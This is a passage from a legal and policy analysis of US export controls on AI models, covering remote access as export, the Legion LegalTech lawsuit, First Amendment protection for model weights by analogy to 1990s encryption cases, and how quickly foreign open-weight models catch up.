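| A Chinese company rents listed chips in Ohio to train a cyberattack model | Covered on the same condition | Covered if the Secretary determines that the use has demonstrated a serious risk |

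Mayer Brown treats the House bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power today, since Congress would not need to grant a power Commerce already had. The Senate sponsors wrote in Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. That somewhat supports the view that Commerce lacks the power, but legislators also write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have, and courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law.

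### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to vacate (cancel) the June order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web (2026)). Legion was an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform".

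Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The emergency-powers law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion claimed that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. But Lutnick did not rely on that law, so winning this point might not have defeated the order. The ECRA claim directly addresses whether access is an export.

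Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on that claim is publicly known. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot when there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could answer that the government must show it won't repeat what it did. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man's lawsuit continue after officials took him off the No Fly List, because they had not shown that they wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reconsider his withdrawal, which helps Legion, but Anthropic's new commitments make an identical order less likely.

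A bigger obstacle is that ECRA exempts Commerce's export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. Judges can't apply that law's usual tests, such as whether the agency acted arbitrarily or misread its statute. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims. They can also claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but the standard for that is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington required it to show that the department had violated a clear and specific statutory command, and the company lost its bid for an injunction.

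The same court would hear an appeal in Legion's case. Congress never wrote that remote access is not an export, so a judge could doubt Commerce's reading and still leave the order in place because Commerce hadn't violated the statute clearly enough. A company that defied an order could raise the question more directly as a defense in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to prove that an export took place. But its executives would risk up to 20 years in prison if they were wrong, so few developers are likely to try.

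### China's draft

China's commerce ministry proposed a clearer rule on October 16, 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. As AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A developer in Hangzhou would need permission to install such a model on a server in Singapore, but not to answer a user in Singapore from a server in Hangzhou.

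BIS made almost the same distinction in January 2025, when it restricted weights but not hosted access. The BIS rule shows that a government can write the distinction in terms companies can apply, but not that the distinction is good security policy, since China also wants foreign customers for its hosted models and a foreign army could still use a hosted model to plan its supplies. The rule also has no bearing on what Congress meant by "export".

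### What would settle the question

A statute that either gives Commerce power over foreigners' remote use of AI models or denies it would be the clearest solution. The House bill would come close to granting that power, although a developer might still dispute whether the hosted model is an "item". Without a statute, a court would have to decide directly whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports or releases the model. Dismissing Legion's case as moot would not decide this, nor would a ruling that Commerce's reading was not clearly forbidden. BIS could withdraw its old opinions and publish new definitions, which would at least give companies fair warning, but it can't give itself a power that Congress withheld.

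Even the House bill would leave open when Commerce should use the power. The Secretary could restrict access to a model after deciding that its use "could pose a serious risk", without any test of how much the model helps a foreign army.

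## Can the government license the publication of software or weights?

An order about hosted access assumes that the developer still controls the model. Suppose instead that the developer of the hypothetical logistics model plans to post its weights for public download on Friday, and that on Wednesday evaluators report a large gain. An official who wants to stop the posting faces an exemption in BIS regulations for technology and software that is available to the public. BIS could change the regulations, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government's power to require a license before publication. The main court decisions on how that limit applies to software come from a 1990s dispute over encryption.

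### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For the first half of the 1990s, the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition under the ITAR, for military reasons. A senior State Department official told a court that foreign forces had used encryption to hide their communications on the battlefield and aboard ships, and that its spread would make those communications harder for the United States to read.

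In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether he had exported a munition without a license. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting a program where foreigners can download it is an export.

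President Clinton moved regulation of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but people still needed licenses to publish it online. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), Commerce defined "export" more broadly for encryption software than for other software. The definition included posting a program on the internet without adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad. Commerce also withheld the usual exceptions for software that was publicly available, resulted from fundamental research or was already available from foreign sources. An author could export a book of encryption code without a license but needed one to export the same code on a floppy disk.

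### Three lawsuits over source code

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to export | What the court decided | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* (1996) | A disk of encryption source code that was already in print | The government could require a license, even if the code was speech | One trial judge's opinion, which binds no other court |
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) | Source code for an encryption method, and instructions in English | The license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech | None, because the court withdrew the opinion |
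| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Encryption programs on a law professor's website | Source code is protected speech, but national security might still justify the controls | Binding on federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

The engineer Philip Karn asked to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* and a disk with source code from it. The State Department allowed the book's export but classified the disk as a munition. Karn sued, and the judge assumed that the code was speech but still ruled for the government, because it was restricting the disk for what it could do on a computer, not for the ideas it expressed. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

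Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper, the source code, and instructions that restated the code in English. The State Department told him he needed a license for all three. It exempted the paper only in June 1995, after he sued.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine. The majority answered that programmers write source code for people to read, that a computer can't use it until another program translates it into object code, and that speech doesn't lose its protection because it has a practical function. The majority expressed no opinion on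 object code.

The majority also objected to the licensing process. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, a standard the judges called "little better than no constraint at all". Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result.

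The government asked for a rehearing. In *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the Department of Justice noted that the panel had also refused to separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. The full Ninth Circuit agreed that September to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Rozenshtein points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that other courts have cited the withdrawn opinion widely even though it has no legal force. Bernstein had also won in the trial court, and a reference entry by Middle Tennessee State University calls that court's 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and speech. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and this one concerned rules that Commerce has since replaced.

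The Commerce Department told Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license but would need one to export an electronic copy. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share what they know about programming. The court did not strike down the controls, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new, looser rules. It also acknowledged that national security might outweigh the interest in exchanging code.

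### How the encryption dispute ended

The government relaxed its encryption export rules before any appeals court had settled whether national security justified them. It announced a looser policy in 1999. Steele, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, objected that officials would still review source code before export. The January 2000 rules were looser than she had expected. They let anyone post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for approval if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

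The appeals court returned *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* to the trial judge in April 2000, and Bernstein then challenged the new rules too (Brausch, 2016). According to an October 2002 statement on the Politech mailing list, cryptographers still had to send encryption software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners. A Justice Department lawyer told the judge that the government wouldn't enforce the rules against cryptographers working together at conferences.

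In October 2003, McCullagh (2003) reported that the judge had dismissed Bernstein's case after the government promised not to enforce parts of the regulations. Brausch says the case was dismissed in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing to sue, while Rozenshtein describes a settlement. None of these accounts reports a court ruling on whether the relaxed rules were constitutional.

The encryption dispute is a weaker precedent for open-weight developers than the slogan "code is speech" implies. The surviving appeals court decision protects source code but leaves open the possibility of a national security exception. The government also had practical reasons to relax its controls, since companies wanted to sell encryption abroad and foreign developers already offered it.

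### The published exclusion

The exclusion for published material covers work made available in libraries, at open conferences, on public websites or through subscriptions sold to anyone who wants one. It also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign reviewer, if the author intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. But an author who restricts people from passing the published material on loses the exclusion.

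Most open-weight models probably qualify because their licenses usually let people share copies, even though they often forbid certain uses. A developer has a weaker claim if it posts weights only for approved users or forbids users to share them.

Published encryption software under ECCN 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Since 2021, publicly available source code that uses standard cryptography has fallen outside the regulations without any notice to the government. Authors must email BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses nonstandard cryptography, such as a secret or homemade algorithm. Published object code is exempt if its source code is public and meets the same conditions.

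BIS made the other exception, for files that can directly produce a firearm, when it took over much of the regulation of guns from the State Department in 2020. It has no similar exception for weights. An is-informed letter sent on Thursday would therefore be a weak way to stop weights from being posted on Friday, because published weights are no longer subject to the EAR. Commerce could argue that the upload exports a file that isn't public yet. But the regulation lists internet posting as a way to publish, and if Commerce were right, no one could safely publish material that needed a license that way.

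BIS could amend the exclusion so that it no longer covers any weights, or no longer covers the weights of models subject to a finding. ECRA would let it do so without advance notice or public comment, so if officials had the text ready, they might finish within days. It is less clear whether the change would survive a constitutional challenge.

### The free choice that nobody could undo

In the January 2025 rule, BIS left the exclusion as it was. For an American developer with weights above the compute threshold, the rule worked as follows:

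| What the developer does | Can it be undone? | License under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts from a Brazilian hospital | Yes, by closing the account, though the hospital keeps its answers | None |
| Stores the weights on its own secure server in Brazil | Usually, by deleting the file | None |
| Gives a copy to a Brazilian company | Only if the company cooperates | Required, with a presumption of denial |
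| Posts the weights for the whole world | No | None |

BIS's main argument for the rule was that nobody can recall copied weights. By that argument, the rule should have controlled posting weights most tightly, but it required no license for posting them. A Brazilian company that couldn't get a license could still download posted weights, and so could the Chinese army.

BIS did not restrict the publication of model weights because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", while the best open-weight models were still behind the best closed ones. That was a fair reason not to restrict the open-weight models of January 2025, but a poor one for exempting all future models. It would not apply to a model that evaluators had found to provide large military uplift.

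Few developers would have published just to escape the rule, because a company that gives away its best model loses most of the revenue it could earn by selling access. The exemption mattered more for developers who already wanted to publish, such as companies that make their money elsewhere, and for anyone acting on principle or out of spite. Publishing a model above the threshold even once would have defeated the purpose of controlling it.

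### Do weights express anything?

If weights aren't speech, the government can require a license to publish them without satisfying the First Amendment rules for speech. Rozenshtein makes the main argument that they aren't speech. People write source code to explain a method to other people as well as to run it, but weights mainly tell a machine what to do. Even a skilled engineer who opens a file of weights sees only a huge list of numbers. The Ninth Circuit noted that Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages. A trillion-parameter model, printed at 1,000 numbers a page, would take up a billion pages.

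Snuffle also differed from weights, which developers post so that people can run them, in a way that helped Bernstein. His code couldn't encrypt anything as it stood because he had left out an essential component, and he wrote it partly to mock the government for controlling encryption but not the functions from which anyone could build it.

Rozenshtein also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that if an object counted as speech whenever it conveyed information about itself, almost everything would be speech. For example, giving someone a padlock to take apart is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make every padlock speech.

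In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that a training process produces the weights, rather than a human writing them. The resulting model can give answers its developers never thought of or don't believe. They conclude that a law restricting weights because they enable dangerous abilities targets what the weights do. They accept that a law forbidding AI to criticize the government would be unconstitutional.

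Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a model is distinct from the programs that run it, because those programs are instructions, while the weights are data that represent a vast collection of human speech. People choose that collection carefully. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis compares this choice to the editorial judgment that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange users' posts.

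Paradis also has a good answer to the objection that weights are unreadable numbers. A person can't read the raw data of a digital photograph or a song either, and the Constitution still protects both. This shows that unreadable data can be speech, but not that weights are speech. A computer decoding a photograph recovers the picture that someone chose to publish, while a computer running a model produces text that depends on the user's request, including plans that the developer never imagined.

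*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on similar editorial choices and on the public's right to receive information. That right could matter even if the weights aren't speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is unprotected, and that model users may have a similar claim. But he replies that most people use models through hosted services and don't need the weights. His reply is weaker for a researcher who has to retrain the model, for a clinic that can't send patients' records to an outside server, and for everyone if no company hosts the model.

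The right to receive information also bears on foreign models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) criticized talk of banning the use of Chinese models in the United States. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wants to download a Chinese model could cite that case, although the government would answer that a model does more than convey information.

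Paradis and Barthold's argument about editorial choices is strongest against laws that control a model's opinions. A restriction based on military uplift targets what a model can do, which favors Rozenshtein's view. But the kind of uplift matters, because exploit code acts on a computer whether or not anyone reads it, while a resupply plan helps only if an officer reads and follows it. Restricting a model because its advice is useful to readers comes closer to restricting speech for its content. A restriction based on a finding about cyber operations is therefore easier to defend in court than one based on a finding about logistics.

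### What the government would have to prove

Even if weights count as speech, the government can sometimes restrict them. Salib and colleagues expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden speech more than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it. Paradis wants courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

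The comparison with free models weakened the policy case for restricting the logistics model, and under either test it is also legal evidence against the restriction. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it. Since the foreign army can already download a model that may be just as good, officials would struggle to prove that stopping publication would reduce the harm.

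Courts tend to defer to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market burdened speech. It upheld the law anyway and accepted officials' predictions about what China might do with users' data. Salib and colleagues also note that the Court has allowed restrictions on speech that materially helps foreign terrorists. But that point rests on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned help given in coordination with particular terrorist groups, and a developer that posts weights for everyone isn't coordinating with anyone.

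A license requirement also stops people before they publish, which courts call a prior restraint and presume unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit explained that the government can justify a prior restraint on national security grounds only by proving that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government didn't try to prove this about Snuffle. For the logistics model, it could easily prove that any damage would be irreparable, but direct and immediate damage would be hard to show because an army would still have to obtain trucks, fuel and trained officers.

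The government met the standard once for a technical article, at least temporarily. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer said he had used only public sources, but the judge relied partly on secret statements from officials. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information. The case suggests that judges will restrain publication when they fear nuclear war, and that the restraint can quickly become useless once others know the secret.

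Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the government a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. That seems right for a rule against publication, and the path is narrowest when the rule rests on findings about ordinary military planning. A developer still couldn't count on getting the whole rule struck down. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), a professor and an inventor challenged the copyright law against breaking digital locks as a prior restraint, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to strike it down. If judges take the same approach to weights, a developer might have to show that the rule is unconstitutional as applied to its own model.

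### Safeguards when the evidence is secret

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it's unclear whether weights are speech but that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is prudent advice for officials, because such a regime could survive even if courts ruled that weights are speech. The protections would also help developers if courts ruled the other way.

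Courts developed the standard protections in cases about films, newspaper boxes and parades. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which involved a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required that any restraint last only a short, fixed time, that a judge review it promptly, and that the censor go to court and bear the burden of proof. Other decisions require clear criteria that limit what officials can refuse.

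In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court later held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech doesn't need all the *Freedman* procedures, though it still needs adequate standards and effective court review. A license requirement based on a compute threshold might qualify for these looser rules, but one based on how useful the model's military advice is would have a weaker claim.

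Even if the finding about the logistics model rested on a classified study with serving Army officers and an intercepted Chinese message, BIS could still set clear criteria. It could announce the smallest gain over the best open-weight model that would block publication, say 10 more workable plans per 100, and keep the test problems secret. The administration's current process for reviewing new models is less clear. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on what it calls a "de facto" licensing system, Conner (2026) notes that the framework hadn't been released and that it was unclear which models it covered.

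A short deadline is also compatible with secrecy. A two-week wait does the developer little harm compared with a publication that nobody can reverse. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2016, when it refused to let Defense Distributed, a Texas company, post files for 3D-printed guns while its lawsuit continued, partly because the files would stay online even if the company eventually lost. But this argument favors the government in every case about weights, so without a firm deadline a temporary hold could last for years.

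Court review is harder to reconcile with secret evidence. A judge can read a classified study in private, but the developer can't challenge what it hasn't seen. Anthropic had seen the report it believed was behind the June order, so it could respond by testing other models. If the report had been classified, a judge might have seen an alarming demonstration and never learned that a much weaker model could do the same thing.

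Judges are also uneasy about relying on classified evidence. The government submitted classified material in the TikTok case, but the Supreme Court decided the case without using it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. A fair process for model weights would go further. The government could give the developer an unclassified summary that states the task, the users, the baseline and the size of the gain, and let a lawyer and a technical expert with security clearances see the rest. The expert could then test freely available models on the same task.

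The burden of proof would often decide the outcome. With a measured gain of 6 plans over the open-weight model and a margin of error of 14, the true gain could be anywhere from a loss of 8 to a gain of 20, so neither side can prove whether it is at least 10. *Freedman* puts the burden on the government, so the developer may publish. If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, as an applicant facing a presumption of denial does, it would have to keep the weights private on the same evidence.

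Current export law fails most of these tests. "National security" is about as vague a standard as it was in 1999, and ECRA prevents companies from using the main law that would let them ask a judge to review a refusal. If a court decided that weights are speech, an is-informed letter against publication would have much the same faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be much easier to defend because it provides for written findings, expiry dates, a fast hearing and access to federal court, but it wouldn't cover the logistics model.

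### What would settle the question

Only a court can decide whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. For a case to arise, BIS would have to remove weights from the exclusion for published material, or Congress would have to restrict their release, and a developer that wanted to publish would then have to sue. A narrow first case would be the most informative. It would involve a named model with a measured military uplift over the best free alternative, and a developer whose only dispute with the government is over publication. A blanket rule against open weights would probably lead to a ruling about overbreadth or bad procedure, as the encryption rules did, and leave the status of weights undecided.

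The government could avoid a ruling by withdrawing the restriction before judgment, as it did with encryption in 2000. If researchers learn to read ideas directly from weights and start using them to explain models to one another, Rozenshtein's contrast between weights and source code will be much weaker.

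## Do controls hold once others have the same software?

Even if a court upheld a restriction on the hypothetical logistics model, the restriction's effect would depend on how soon a foreign army could get an equally good model from someone else. The United States has faced the same problem with encryption, supercomputer processors and hacking tools.

### Foreign encryption in the 1990s

While Daniel Bernstein and others challenged the encryption rules in court, researchers were counting the encryption products that foreign companies already offered. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, and the producing countries included Russia and Iran.

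At least 167 of the 805 products used encryption methods that the survey classed as strong. Many others offered DES, an older American encryption standard that a purpose-built machine had cracked in under three days in 1998. The total therefore overstates the number of good substitutes, although a foreign army needs only one of them.

Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. Part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency warned that foreign products might be less secure than their labels claimed and that customers couldn't tell.

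The controls also helped foreign competitors. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee described Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by selling stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years Brokat had half of the European market.

The controls were meant to let American intelligence keep reading foreign military messages. These figures don't show how many it could still read because of them, and that number is secret. A defender of the controls can fairly say that they gave American intelligence extra years of access even as the alternatives multiplied. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says only that the 1999 count "arguably" led to changes in the rules. When the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, it kept the power to review sales of strong encryption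 to foreign governments and military organizations, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

The controls did harm long after they ended. American companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and many servers and browsers still supported it in 2015. That year, researchers showed that an attacker could force a connection to use the weak encryption and then break it.

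### Intel processors and Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2, a supercomputer that China's National University of Defense Technology built with Intel chips, became the fastest in the world in 2013. China planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* reported that the upgrade would have raised its speed from 33 petaflops to more than 110 (a petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second). According to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*, the U.S. Commerce Department told Intel in 2014 that it needed a license to supply the chips, then refused its application.

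In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the university and three national supercomputing centers to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters generally can't supply without a license. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) attributes the decision to the university's Tianhe machines, which were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Officials acted on a finding about how the university used the chips, which anyone else could still buy.

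Sixteen months later, China had Sunway TaihuLight, a computer built with Chinese processors that reached 93 petaflops, about three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Critics of export controls often cite TaihuLight as proof that the embargo backfired. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) thought the embargo probably hadn't affected TaihuLight's timing, because its designers already planned to use Chinese chips. He also thought that with the Intel chips, Tianhe-2 would have reached about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight came online.

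The embargo did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade by about two years. The university designed its own accelerator, a chip that does much of the arithmetic, to replace Intel's. Feldman (2017) reported on the work in September 2017 in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. The figure in the title is a theoretical peak. By June 2018 the upgraded machine had a measured speed of 61.4 petaflops, according to the TOP500 (2018) ranking of supercomputers. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra told SC16 (2016), a supercomputing conference, that China had invested heavily in its own designs after the embargo, so the embargo also made China a stronger competitor.

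Buyers got around even this control on hardware. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* says the control ended direct sales to the Chinese military but didn't stop shell companies from buying the chips, and that the university's newer supercomputers still used banned Intel processors. In April 2021 BIS listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organizations, this time with a presumption of denial. The public record doesn't show whether any of this slowed Chinese work on nuclear weapons.

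### Hacking tools and the people who defend against them

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that they were targeting spyware that companies sell to governments. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* counts 41 member states. They included Russia, but not China or Israel, a major exporter of spyware.

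The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, which would have made criminals of people who took infected laptops across a border.

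Spyware on a dissident's phone fits this definition, but so does an exploit that a security tester writes to prove a bank's server has a flaw. The tester's toolkit is a controlled product because it delivers the exploit to the server, and the tester's explanation of how to build the exploit is controlled technology. Attackers and defenders use the same technique, and the definition applied whether or not the computer's owner had agreed.

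The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its version as a proposed rule in May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The law firm Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* noted that exporters would have needed a license for every destination but Canada, with very few exceptions. BIS also proposed a presumption of denial for products that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

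Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router and wants to send the company a working method of attack so that its engineers can fix the flaw. Under BIS's proposal, she might have needed one license to send it and another to discuss it with an Indian colleague at the next desk, and attackers could have exploited the flaw while she waited. But she could have posted the method online, where criminals could also find it, without a license, because the EAR doesn't cover published information. The proposal would thus have made it harder to warn the company privately than to publish the method, even though a private warning is safer.

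The proposal's Federal Register page records 264 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Privacy International said the American text lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research, and its criticism is especially credible because it wanted controls on spyware. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk from Wassenaar's rules. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them.

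The American government never adopted the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members narrowed the control on operating tools to "command and control" products and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS published a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule allows most of these tools to go to most countries without a license. Exporters still need one for many sales to governments in countries such as China and Russia, and for any sale where they have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

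The final rule works better because it depends on who will use a tool and with whose consent. An AI control worded as "models able to find vulnerabilities and write exploits" would repeat the 2015 mistake, since defenders need those abilities too. Meanwhile, companies kept selling spyware. Italy began applying the 2013 agreement in 2015 but still gave Hacking Team, a leading spyware company, a broad export license, which it revoked only in 2016. NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware from Israel.

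### How far open-weight models trail

Developers abroad have also been quick to produce AI models comparable to American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on November 4, 2026. Several earlier open-weight models had been two to six months behind.

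The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1, 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model to reach its score on Raschka's index. So less than six months after Amazon's warning led officials to restrict Fable 5, Amazon published the weights of a model at about the same general level. The index measures overall ability, so the similar scores don't mean that Ergo is equally good at cyberattacks.

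Open-weight models usually trail further in cyber operations. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated corporate networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Two closed models from April scored 162 and 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

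A model can lag by very different amounts in different skills. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index when it came out. But in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it far weaker at cyber operations. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for it, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. So neither the general lag nor the cyber lag is a safe guide to the lag in military logistics, which nobody has published.

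AISI wrote on December 8 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on June 9, 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If so, the lag might have been even shorter had Moonshot kept the data.

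The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued in a November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The report cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. A five-month gap is not much smaller than a six-month one, and Zhipu's model scores slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. More importantly, Zhipu is on the Entity List, and American restrictions on supplying the company did not prevent it from producing the leading open-weight model for cyber operations.

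American companies have found these models good enough for ordinary business. The committee found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, chose them because they were cheap, easy to customize and close to the best American models in performance. A foreign military's supply staff could choose them for the same reasons, but a model that handles customer service well may still plan a military resupply badly.

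### Copying, theft and falling costs

Some of Chinese developers' progress comes from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. Sources disagree about how much this practice, called distillation, contributes. In November, Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

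The lag might be longer if Chinese developers lost access to American models. An order against hosted access could then deny a foreign army the restricted model and delay the open-weight substitute. But a rule against serving foreigners won't stop a developer that already uses false accounts unless the American company can identify it. The developer could also collect answers from another American model that the order doesn't cover.

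Theft would remove the lag entirely. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights. When Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. That was a leak of a fairly weak model, and there is too little public evidence to estimate how often a government might steal a strong one. Requiring a license for lawful transfers does little to prevent theft, except through conditions on how the weights are stored, like those in the January 2025 rule.

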